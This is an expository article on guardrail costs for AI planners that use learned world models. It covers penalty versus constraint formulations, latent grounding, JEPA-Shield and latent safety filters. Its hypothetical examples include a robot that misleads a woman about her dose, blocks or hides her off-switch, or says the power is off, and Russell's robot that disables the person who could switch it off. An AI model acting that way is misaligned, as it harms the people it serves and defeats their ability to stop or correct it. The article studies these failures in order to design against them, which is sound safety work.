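# Guardrail costs for harm, deception and loss of human control in AI systems that plan with learned world models

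## What a guardrail cost is and why harm is hard to write into one

A guardrail cost is a fixed term in the objective of an AI system that plans its actions, meant to rule out unsafe plans whatever the system's task. It is part of designs in which the system learns a world model, which predicts how an action changes the state of the world, and then searches for the action sequence whose predicted results have the lowest cost. LeCun (2022) proposed an influential design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) gave the safety terms the name "guardrail" and presented them as a way to make AI safe by construction.

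A cost takes the model's internal description of a situation and returns a number. In a learned world model, that description is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Harm is hard to write into a cost because the program needs more than the instruction "penalise harm"; it needs a rule that turns each list into an amount of harm.

A household robot with a camera, an arm and a speaker could harm an elderly woman while giving her medicine, by handing her two tablets when the doctor prescribed one. It could mislead her by saying that the doctor has doubled the dose. It could also stop her from switching it off, perhaps by parking between her chair and the wall switch that cuts its power. The robot could do any of these without malice, simply because that action has the lowest predicted cost of reaching a state in which the tablets are gone from the box.

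### The planning loop

In LeCun's design a camera image $x$ first goes through an encoder $E$, a neural network that turns observations into a latent state $z$, the list of numbers by which the world model represents the situation. A planner then proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$. The world model $P$ predicts the latent state that follows the first action, takes that prediction as the starting point for the next action, and continues to the end of the sequence:

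$$\hat z_0 = E(x), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

A cost function scores the predicted states, and the planner changes the actions to lower the score, either by following the gradient of the cost or by searching discrete options. After many rounds, the robot carries out only the first action or the first few, takes a new image and plans again. Control engineers have long used this scheme, called model-predictive control. The main novelty, as Dawid and LeCun explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), is that the machine learns the predictive model.

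*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the loop running on a real robot arm. The encoder turns each camera frame into a block of 16 × 16 × 1408 numbers, about 360,000. The researchers trained the action-dependent predictor on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. They gave the system a picture of the goal, and it scored each candidate plan by how far the predicted latent state was from the picture's latent state. The planner draws action sequences at random, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and after several rounds sends one action to the arm. In reaching tests, the arm came within 4 cm of its target.

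The cost in that system measures only distance to the goal, which *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes as standard for such models. The *V-JEPA 2* researchers did cap each movement at about 13 cm, because larger movements were unlike most of the training data. That limit was easy to set because commands to an arm are in known units. The latent state has no units, so there is no obvious way to set a limit on it.

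### What a JEPA predicts and what it leaves out

The model on that arm is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the type of world model that LeCun favours. It predicts the future latent state, a list of numbers, from the present one, whereas a video generator predicts the pixels of future frames. Training reduces the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the images that actually follow. If training did only this, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by producing the same latent state for every image, which would be useless. Training therefore also pushes the latent states to carry as much information about the images as possible.

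The latent state is a compromise between completeness and predictability. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork in the road, it may include the car's position, orientation and speed but omit the roadside trees and the texture of the pavement. An auxiliary variable can represent what the past does not determine, such as whether the car goes left or right. LeCun considers the omissions the main advantage of the design, because no model can predict the movement of every leaf.

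A JEPA's representations make guardrails harder to write. The model has no built-in way to turn a predicted state back into a picture, so an overseer cannot just look at the future the planner is considering. Designers also don't choose item by item what the encoder drops. LeCun writes that the architecture of the encoder and predictor determines this implicitly, though designers can bias the outcome by also training the model to predict variables they care about. For example, the dose printed on a medicine bottle occupies a small patch of the image, and a guardrail on doses cannot work if the encoder has discarded it.

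### Penalties and constraints

In the 2024 lecture LeCun separates a task cost, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail costs, which apply along the whole predicted trajectory. If the planner minimises a weighted sum of them, the total cost of a plan is

$$C = C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_T) + \sum_i \lambda_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_i(\hat z_t),$$

where each $G_i$ is a guardrail cost, zero for a safe state and positive for an unsafe one, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The alternative is to treat the guardrails as constraints. The planner then minimises $C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_T)$ alone, but only over plans for which $G_i(\hat z_t) \le \varepsilon_i$ at every step, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the permitted level.

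The two can produce different behaviour. Suppose the evening tablet is due and the woman has fallen asleep in her armchair. The robot can wait until she wakes, or put the tablet in her mouth at once, which might choke her. Let the task cost be the number of minutes the tablet is late, and let the choking hazard count as a violation of size 1 with a weight of 60.

| Plan | Task cost | Violation | Total with penalty | Permitted if violation must be 0 |
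|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, when she will sleep 40 minutes | 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| Wait, when she will sleep 2 hours | 120 | 0 | 120 | Yes |
| Put the tablet in her mouth now | 0 | 1 | 60 | No |

When the woman takes a short nap, waiting for her to wake has a task cost of 40, which is less than the penalty of 60 for putting the tablet in her mouth while she sleeps, so the robot waits. When she takes a long nap, waiting has a task cost of 120 and the penalty is still 60, so the robot puts the tablet in her mouth while she sleeps. The constraint rules out that plan on both evenings, however late the tablet will be. In general, a penalty fails to prevent a violation whenever the task gain exceeds the penalty's weight times the size of the violation.

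Raising the weight makes the guardrail act as a constraint if the penalty for even the smallest violation exceeds the most any plan can gain on the task. But violations usually come in degrees. With a weight of 1,000, a hazard that scores 0.05 adds a penalty of only 50, which the two-hour nap again outweighs.

For some problems, no weight gives the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$. If a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the limit, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For every $c$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit but has the highest possible task cost. The method fails because the penalty applies to all of $\sin x$. If it applies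 only to the excess over 0.5, any weight above about 1.73 gives $\pi/6$, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. Their paper is about training neural networks, but the same mathematics applies to planning.

Their argument about accountability probably matters more here. A constraint sets a level that an inspector can check, and relaxing it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

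Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Sometimes no available plan satisfies every limit, so the designer must specify what the robot does instead. Because the world model's predictions are uncertain, the designer must also decide whether a limit has to hold on average or in the worst predicted case; LeCun's lecture allows for either. Most importantly, a constraint can only prevent harms that its function $G_i$ detects. If $G_i$ returns zero for a choking hazard, forbidding positive values won't rule out plans that create one.

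Current practice is to use weighted sums. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) writes the planning cost of existing JEPA world models as a goal cost plus a weighted uncertainty term. LeCun's 2022 equations are also weighted sums.

### The intrinsic cost and the critic

Those equations divide the cost differently from the 2024 lecture. In LeCun's position paper the cost of a state has a part that never learns and a part that does:

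$$C(z) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(z) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(z).$$

The $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, a module that designers hard-wire and training never alters. LeCun insists on this immutability to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, he suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery, as well as social terms, such as one that makes human pain unpleasant to the machine. Guardrails also belong in this module. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary his employer Meta AI published a few months earlier, lists the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs.

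The $TC_j$ make up the critic, a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost from the current state. The system stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed them and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error $\|IC(z_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(z_\tau)\|^2$, where $\delta$ is the delay between a state and its consequence. If the medicine robot has often bumped into a door frame after taking a corner fast, the critic learns to assign a high cost to the fast approach before another collision happens.

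A critic trained this way misses whatever the intrinsic cost misses. If no intrinsic term rises when the woman receives a false statement about her dose, the critic has no data from which to learn to predict a cost for false statements. Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people, which suggests a wider role. But it is unclear how the critic would learn norms through the squared error above, unless the intrinsic cost already responds to something like human approval.

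Making the functions $IC_i$ immutable also doesn't ensure that a guardrail works, because another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ to suit the task, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun recommended that the configurator do no more than adjust these weights, because more complex changes could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". That is the position paper's only mention of safety guardrails, and it does not specify what the terms would be.

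Value learning is an alternative to writing such terms by hand. It means inferring from human data what people want or judge good, so that a machine can act on it. A robot might watch experienced nurses give medicine and infer the objective behind their behaviour. LeCun's position paper lists inferring an objective from expert behaviour as one of four ways to specify what an agent does, and says that this would produce part of the critic. It does not propose the method for the intrinsic cost, where the guardrails are. One commenter under the LessWrong post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* complained, slightly unfairly, that the paper ignores the possibility of learning human preferences.

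### The grounding problem

Whoever supplies the guardrail, by hand or from data, must solve the grounding problem of connecting the concept of harm to the latent states in which harm is present. No coordinate of $z$ is labelled "harm", "tablet" or "woman". Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked how a designer could reliably point to anything in a learned model that may keep changing, and said human beings were especially hard to pick out. The post itself is more hopeful. It says that when a system plans explicitly, overseers can inspect the future it predicts, provided that they can read its hidden states.

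JEPA training does not determine what each latent coordinate means. As *Social-JEPA* (2026) explains, you can multiply every latent state of a trained encoder by any invertible matrix $A$ and adjust the predictor to match, and if the original pair predicted perfectly, the new pair will too. Two robots trained separately on the same videos could therefore use quite different coordinates, and a guardrail written for one robot's coordinates would be meaningless in the other's.

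Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) that a particular kind of JEPA training can narrow this freedom. They assume a world whose true variables are independent, follow a bell curve and change over time by a simple random process. Under those conditions, the best learned state equals the true variables up to an unknown rotation or reflection. But a rotation can still mix the variables. Suppose the true variables are the dose $d$ and the robot's distance $s$ from the wall switch, each on a standard scale. A 45-degree rotation gives the coordinates $(d+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(d-s)/\sqrt2$, and a cap on either one limits neither the dose nor the distance.

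The same paper by Klindt and colleagues explains why the task cost avoids this problem. Planning in the learned coordinates gives the same plans as planning in the true ones if rotation leaves the cost unchanged. Distance to a goal has that property when the goal goes through the same encoder, so a picture of the goal is enough and nobody has to label the learned variables. The theorem does not cover a rule like "keep the dose below this level", which depends on one particular direction in the space. The learned variables may also match the true ones less well on real data. On a simulated two-jointed arm, the fit between them reached 0.95, where 1 is perfect, with data sampled as the theory requires, but never exceeded 0.5 on recordings of the arm pursuing goals.

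*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) goes a step further and undoes the rotation. Its method works when no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities, and it makes each learned coordinate equal to one true variable, apart from order and sign. Its example is a household robot that must slide a cup while a knife stays still, which is awkward if one number mixes the positions of both. Once the coordinates are separate, naming them looks feasible for physical things, because one can move the cup and see which number changes. It is hard to see how to do this for harm, which is a judgement about many variables together and may have no single quantity to move.

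Even ordinary physical limits take extra work to enforce. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) note that latent predictions do not directly show whether a robot will respect physical constraints. They add one model that converts predicted latent states into relative motion and another that identifies unsafe geometry in the current image. A separate check then screens plans against the physical limits, with a margin for prediction error. In their parking tests, the system succeeded in 82 to 99 per cent of runs, with no observed violations. Such models have something definite to learn because instruments can measure distances and angles, but no comparable instrument can measure whether a person has been misled.

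Even with better coordinates, the designer would face another obstacle, because harm, deception and loss of control may not be properties of any single state. Suppose the woman is asleep in her chair at nine o'clock and the pillbox is empty. She may have taken the right dose, or the robot may have thrown the tablets away. On many accounts, whether she is harmed also depends on how she would otherwise have fared. If she believes that her dose is two tablets, whether the robot deceived her depends on what the doctor prescribed and what the robot told her earlier. Her control over the robot depends on what would happen if she reached for the switch, even on an evening when she doesn't. The guardrail terms in the formula above score one predicted state at a time. To detect any of these things, the designer would have to store the relevant history in the state, or run the world model again with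 different actions and compare the results.

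## The view that hand-written guardrails are enough

LeCun agrees that good objectives are hard to design, but he expects engineers to write adequate guardrails one rule at a time and add more when problems appear. He thinks this can work because a guardrail inside the planning loop constrains a system more tightly than training does. His new company, AMI, is building on the idea. The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025), a podcast interview, introduces AMI as a developer of world models that predict in an abstract representation space.

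### Guardrails inside the search

LeCun usually makes the case by comparing his preferred design with large language models, which developers make safer by training them on examples of good and bad answers. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he argued that such training can never guarantee a model's behaviour, because the training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. In his design, guardrails apply at inference time, while the system works out what to do.

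When the guardrails act as constraints, a strange request can change the task cost, but the planner still rejects every plan it predicts will break a limit. This is what LeCun means by "safe by construction". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the remaining risk to the risk of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

But the constraints apply only to predicted states. For the woman with the medicine robot to be safe, the real states must stay close to the predicted ones, and a low guardrail cost must mean that she is not harmed. LeCun seems to accept that either condition can fail. In June 2026, 鉅亨網, a Chinese-language financial news site, reported that he had conceded that the cost might be badly designed and the world model's predictions might be inaccurate. He called such failures debuggable and verifiable, unlike a language model's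 hallucinations. The report appears to draw on a May 2026 podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026).

The claim about debugging is partly right. If the robot hands over two tablets, an engineer can look up what the world model predicted and what each guardrail term returned. The world model was at fault if it predicted one tablet, and the guardrail was at fault if the model predicted two and the guardrail returned zero cost. But the engineer needs a way to read "two tablets" out of a predicted latent state, so debugging depends on the same grounding as the guardrail.

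### Adding up simple rules

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed that AI systems need something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own plan to "hardwire the architecture" so that systems can only pursue objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The news site Crest Africa quotes him naming "submission to humans" and "empathy" as essential. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he also proposed many low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

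LeCun likens these rules to the instincts that evolution hard-wired into animals. He adds that parental instincts also lead humans and many other species to protect helpless or cute creatures outside their own species, as a side effect. The example supports him, since a crude built-in signal evidently can produce real care. But a kitten can trigger that signal as well as a child can, which shows the weakness of relying on it.

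LeCun's 2022 position paper has an older list, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in his critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In that list, the cost falls when the machine perceives joy in nearby humans. It rises when the machine wields dangerous tools or is in an "easily-recognizable dangerous situation", such as being close to a fire. This last item covers only dangers that are easy to recognize.

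When rules act as constraints, each new rule can only shrink the set of permitted plans, which is a good reason to expect many simple rules to protect people better than a few. But the robot still carries out the remaining plan that best meets its objective, and that plan may be worse for people than the one the new rule removed. If a rule forbids putting a tablet in a sleeping woman's mouth, the robot may instead crush the tablet into her tea, which she will drink without knowing what is in it. The designer can forbid that too. But in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Richard Mallah objected that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly.

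### What each rule has to measure

How much of a rule an engineer can write by hand depends on whether a program can obtain the quantities the rule uses. LeCun's examples differ widely in this respect.

| Rule | What the code needs | Where the value could come from | What is hard to write by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit force | Force at the gripper | A force sensor | How much force is safe for the thing it touches |
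| Move slowly near people | Arm speed, distance to the nearest person, whether the arm holds a knife | Joint sensors, a camera and trained detectors | What counts as a person or a knife |
| Avoid causing pain | How much pain a person feels, now and later | Her own reports, her face and voice | Almost everything except the limit |
| Submit to humans | Whose orders count, and whether those people could still stop the robot | A log of commands, and predictions about actions nobody takes | What all the ways of escaping control have in common |

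A force limit is the easiest guardrail to build. It can be written as $G = \max(0, F - F_{\max})$, where $F$ is the force in newtons and $F_{\max}$ is the limit. The robot records forces as it moves, so engineers can train a network to predict future readings from latent states without human labels. Choosing $F_{\max}$ is harder, because the force that frees a stuck drawer could injure a person's wrist. The designer can set the limit low enough for a wrist and leave some drawers shut, or make it depend on what the gripper is touching, which the robot then has to recognise.

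The rule about swinging an arm depends on recognizing people. The designer can write $G = \max(0, v - v_{\max})$ whenever the distance $d$ to the nearest person is below some $d_{\min}$, with a lower $v_{\max}$ if the arm holds a knife. But engineers get $d$ from a trained network, because the system has to identify which objects are people. LeCun's favourite success, automatic emergency braking in cars, relies on convolutional neural networks, the type of image-recognition network he pioneered. The rule also needs exceptions, since a robot can't hand someone a tablet without coming within arm's reach.

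A limit on pain is easy to write, but no sensor measures pain directly, so a program would have to score signs of it, such as a grimace or a cry. These signs can be a poor guide to the woman's welfare. An injection that does her good may make her wince, while an overdose of a sedative removes every sign of distress. A robot that minimised visible pain would have a reason to give the overdose. A term that rewards joy has a similar weakness if the code can only detect smiles.

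Part of a submission guardrail is easy to write, such as a rule that the motors stop when someone says "stop". In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the harder part with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is $p$, the robot earns $1-p$ on average by leaving the button alone and 1 by pressing it. Pressing is better for every $p$ above zero, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct for survival.

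LeCun answered that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent such behaviour, and that leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. He is right about Russell's example, where a penalty above $p$ for pressing the button, or a constraint against pressing it, removes the incentive. But such a term has to specify the button. The medicine robot has a wall switch instead, and it could block the switch by parking in front of it, hide it by moving a lamp, or tell the woman that the power is already off. An engineer can write a rule against each of these actions once somebody has thought of it. A rule against all of them would have to refer to their shared effect, which is that she could no longer stop the robot if she tried. Researchers have proposed formal measures of that kind of control, but no sensor detects it.

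### JEPA-Shield

JEPA-Shield, the parking system by Kim and colleagues, is the best evidence that hand-written rules can work on top of a learned latent state. A simulated vehicle has to reach a parking space without hitting anything, leaving the work area or, if it has a trailer, jackknifing. The researchers wrote those three rules as ordinary geometry. The world model is a small JEPA called LeWorldModel, which learned from images and actions without safety labels. The researchers froze it before adding anything else.

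They then trained the motion model and the unsafe-area model on simulator labels from roughly 12,000 to 13,000 recorded episodes in each setting. The motion model predicts the vehicle's future positions and headings relative to where it is now. The unsafe-area model maps unsafe areas, and its training penalized missed hazards more heavily than false alarms.

To set the margin for prediction error, the researchers set aside 1,000 recorded drives and gave each one a score equal to its worst prediction error:

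$$R_c = \max_{h,d} \frac{\left|\Delta x^{(c)}_{h,d} - \widehat{\Delta x}^{(c)}_{h,d}\right|}{\sigma_{h,d}}.$$

Here $\Delta x_{h,d}$ is the true value of coordinate $d$ (a position or a heading) at step $h$, the hat marks the prediction, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error seen in training for that coordinate and step. The method, called conformal prediction, sorts the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 951st as the threshold $\hat q$. If a new drive is statistically like the old ones, its score has at least a 95 per cent probability of being at or below $\hat q$. When it is, the true path lies within $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$ of the prediction at every step, so the rules must hold for every position in that range.

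The last component, the shield, checks each candidate plan step by step from the beginning. It keeps steps for as long as the vehicle could still brake to a halt afterwards without breaking a rule. If even the first step fails, the vehicle uses a stopping manoeuvre that has already passed the check. The planner averages the candidates to produce the final plan, so the shield checks that plan too. If one safe path passes to the left of a pillar and another to the right, their average could hit the pillar.

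Kim and colleagues ran 96 parking tasks in each of three settings, one of them a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the vehicle parked successfully and the percentage of tractor-trailer runs with a violation.

| System | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car, photorealistic | Unsafe runs, tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned estimate of clearance, with a penalty | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 41.7 |
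| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 | 34.4 |
| JEPA-Shield without the error margin | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 | Above 0 |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 | 0 |

The system in the top row used a trained network to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle and added a large penalty when the estimate was negative. Planning with decoded motion was much better at parking the trailer, but without the shield about a third of the runs were still unsafe. Most of the safety came from enforcing the rules as constraints, with a margin for error. When the full system failed, it was because it did not park the trailer.

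The task cost also had to be in physical units. When LeWorldModel planned in the usual way, by reducing the latent distance to an image of the goal, it succeeded in at least 97 per cent of tests with goals about a metre away. With goals four metres away, it succeeded in at most 21 per cent, and it never completed the car or tractor-trailer parking tasks in the geometric simulator.

These are strong results for a narrow problem. With no violations in 288 runs, the true violation rate could still be about 1 per cent, or about 3 per cent based on the 96 tractor-trailer runs alone. The 95 per cent guarantee covers a single plan carried out without replanning, but the tested system replanned every fifth of a second. The guarantee also covers only errors in predicted motion, so it would not hold if a parked car were missing from the map of unsafe areas.

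The guarantee also assumes that the plan the system chooses resembles the calibration drives. Those drives came from experts and existing controllers, while the tractor-trailer planner builds each plan from 3,840 sampled candidates. A search that large might favour plans that look good because the model is wrong about them.

The system also assumes that obstacles stay still over the planning horizon of about five or six seconds. That is reasonable for parked cars, but a person walking behind the vehicle would break the assumption, so even LeCun's rule against running people over goes beyond what the tests covered.

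In JEPA-Shield, people wrote the rules, but trained networks supply the positions and unsafe areas the rules apply to. Other researchers train a network to judge directly whether a state will lead to failure, which leaves less to write by hand. Kim and colleagues could use written rules for this judgement because a simulator can provide a vehicle's exact position.

### A decoder for empathy or submission

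A similar decoder for empathy would have to output a number for each person at each predicted step, such as pain on a scale from 0 to 10. There is some hope of building one, because patients can rate their pain and the conformal method works for any number whose true value someone later records. If predictions were within 2 points of patients' ratings in 95 per cent of held-out cases, a designer who wanted pain to stay below 3 could require a predicted value below 1.

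But even an accurate pain decoder would fall short of empathy. A strict limit on pain would forbid an injection that the woman needs, and she might rate herself comfortable for hours after a dangerous double dose. The decoder would need to output something closer to whether the plan is good for her overall. Nobody can measure that afterwards the way they can read a trailer's position from a simulator.

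For submission, the decoder could estimate at every predicted step whether the robot would stop if the woman reached for the switch at that moment. Engineers could run thousands of simulated evenings in which a simulated woman reaches for the switch at random moments, and record whether the power went off within two seconds. A decoder trained on those records could learn to flag a robot parked between her chair and the wall. It would probably miss a robot that had told her the power was already off, because the simulated woman reaches for the switch regardless of what the robot tells her.

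JEPA-Shield also depends on a fallback that is nearly always safe, which is to stop. A household robot may not have one, because stopping halfway through lifting the woman out of her chair could hurt her.

LeCun's best available reply is that engineers don't need to decode submission, because they can build much of it into the machine. The planner minimizes whatever task cost it is given, so designers can restrict who can set that cost. This fits how LeCun describes the relationship between people and AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than their supervisors, and says that "we will still be their boss" because people will tell them what to work on.

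Access to the task cost doesn't solve Russell's problem, since a robot with a properly assigned task can still gain by blocking the switch. LeCun could turn to physical substitutes, such as a switch that cuts the current in hardware, so that no software can override it. A no-parking zone could keep the space around the switch clear, and JEPA-Shield suggests that a planner can respect such a zone. The designer could also limit what the robot says about medicine to reading the label aloud.

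For one robot with a few duties in one home, this seems a good solution. It makes the robot somewhat less useful, because a robot that can only read labels can't tell the woman whether to take the tablet with food. This loss grows with the range of things a system does. A general assistant that talks freely and acts through other people's computers has many more ways to mislead its users or escape their control, and few of them can be prevented by a physical restriction as simple as a no-parking zone.

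### Fixing rules after they fail

LeCun does not expect the first set of rules to be complete. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He argued that the important thing is to have a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear. He expects this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, while laws and education only shape human behaviour from outside. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave, so he does not think people should write everything by hand.

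This is in slight tension with LeCun's position paper, in which neither learning nor outside intervention can change the intrinsic cost. The two are consistent if the cost stays fixed while each machine is in use and engineers revise it between versions.

Automatic emergency braking is LeCun's main example of safety that already works. LeCun and Manyika say it reduces frontal collisions by 40 per cent, citing a 2015 study by Brian Fildes and colleagues. According to its title, that study covered low-speed braking systems and rear-end crashes, so the evidence is narrower than the claim. Braking is still a good example of the method because the system works with distance and speed, and crashes leave damage that people can count. Engineers can therefore find out whether a new version is an improvement.

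Iteration also requires that people survive the failures they learn from. LeCun thinks it is implausible that the risk of accidentally building an existential threat is high. He argued in the same debate that if safeguards did fail, a second machine designed only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing resources. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Russell disagreed partly about how much risk to tolerate. LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

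A more ordinary difficulty is that some failures go unnoticed. LeCun gave Facebook as an example of correcting an objective, since it had stopped maximising clicks and, later, time spent in the app. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because a system connected to billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. He added that regulators can measure and tax pollution, but the harm from manipulating people's preferences and beliefs is very hard to assess. Similarly, the medicine robot's makers may get a complaint if it bumps into the woman and bruises her, but if it convinces her that the doctor has doubled her dose, she has no reason to complain and they have no reason to write a new rule.

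## The view that the cost should be learned from labelled examples and then frozen

People can often recognise a harm that they could not write a rule for, so some researchers build guardrails from human judgements. People label recorded situations as safe or unsafe, and a network learns to predict the labels from the latent state. The designers then freeze the network so that it stays the same while the system is in use. In robotics, this approach has produced the latent safety filter, a learned check that blocks or replaces a proposed action likely to lead to failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed it in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for accidents such as spilling the contents of a bag, which are easy to see but hard to describe in an equation.

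### How a latent safety filter works

The method starts with a trained world model and a set of recorded images. People mark each image as safe or as a failure. A small network called a classifier then learns to give every latent state a failure margin $\ell(z)$, a number that should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Training penalises a safe example whose margin is below some small positive number $m$, and a failure whose margin is above $-m$:

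$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, m-\ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\, m+\ell(z)).$$

The failure set consists of all latent states with a negative margin, including the many unlabelled ones. Training fits the classifier to the labels, so nobody has to know which numbers in $z$ represent a spill.

The margin by itself gives too little warning. A glass tipping off a table hasn't spilled anything yet, so a person might well label the picture safe. The filter therefore also needs to identify states from which no action can prevent a failure. It does this with a safety value $V$, defined by the safety Bellman equation:

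$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(P(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

A state's value is the lower of its own margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach from it. This equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Taking the minimum prevents a long run of good states from making up for a single bad one. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, allows this because it adds up rewards over time.

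Suppose the medicine robot is sliding a glass of water across a table to the woman.

| Situation | What the robot can do next | Margin | Value | Value with discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass in the middle of the table | Hold it still, or push it off the edge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glass tipping off the edge | Nothing that stops it falling | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Water on the floor | Nothing that undoes the spill | −1 | −1 | −1 |

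We solve the equation by setting each state's value to its margin, then applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The spill stays at −1. The tipping glass has a margin of 1, but only the spill can follow it, so its value drops to $\min\{1, -1\} = -1$. In the middle of the table, the robot can hold the glass still, so the value there is $\min\{1, \max\{1, -1\}\} = 1$. If the planner proposes the push, the filter runs the world model one step ahead and gets a state with a value of −1. It then replaces the push with the backup action, holding the glass still, which has the highest value.

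A latent space has far too many states for a table like this. Researchers instead train one network to estimate $V$ and another to choose the backup action, using reinforcement learning on trajectories that the world model generates, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything at this stage. The training software needs an equation whose repeated updates settle on a single answer, which the one above doesn't guarantee. The usual solution is a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

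$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(P(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the tipping glass gets $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$, which is still negative. But discounting limits how far ahead the filter can detect a failure. If the margin is 1 until the failure and −1 from then on, a state in which failure is certain after $n$ steps has the value $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is positive from seven steps onwards, so the filter would accept a state that is bound to end in a spill. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is positive from 69 steps onwards, or about 14 seconds for a robot that acts five times a second. An overdose can take hours to cause injury, so the designers would have to push $\gamma$ even closer to 1 or have people label the wrong dose itself as the failure.

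The value can serve as a guardrail cost if we define $G(z) = \max(0, -V(z))$ and require $G(z) = 0$. More often, the filter is separate from the planner and checks only the action the planner has chosen. The same filter can then protect people from any planner or from a human operator's mistakes.

### Spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, on a simulated arm that had to avoid toppling blocks, and on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. The car test is mainly a check on the method, because engineers can calculate the right answer for it. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues later ran a version of the car test in *AnySafe* (2025), using 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe. The latent filter's backup actions kept the car safe when started from 90.8 per cent of these states, compared with 96.0 per cent for a filter that received the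 car's true position.

The Skittles are a better example of why someone would want labels. To write a rule against spilling them, an engineer would have to represent the shape of a soft bag and how the sweets slide inside it. Nakamura and colleagues labelled images by hand instead. The robot spilled sweets in about 73 per cent of 15 runs without the filter and about 26 per cent of 15 runs with it.

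The difference is unlikely to be luck, but with so few runs the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8 to 55 per cent. The method has no formal assurance because both the classifier and the value are approximations. The filter also made errors when the researchers replaced the Skittles with M&Ms. Nakamura and colleagues attribute many of the remaining spills to sweets that the cameras could not see inside the bag. A more serious failure occurred when the open end of the bag was out of view. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that the latent state contains the features that matter for safety.

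### Choosing the constraint after training

A classifier trained on spills knows only about spills. In AnySafe, the user can specify a new constraint while the robot is in use by giving it a picture of the unwanted result. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$, and the failure margin becomes

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos\big(h(z), h(z_c)\big),$$

where $h$ is a small trained network called a projector, and the cosine measures how similar its two outputs are. A state counts as a failure when it is too similar to the picture. During training, Agrawal and colleagues drew random images from the world model's data and treated each as if a user had supplied it, so that a single value network learned to handle many constraints.

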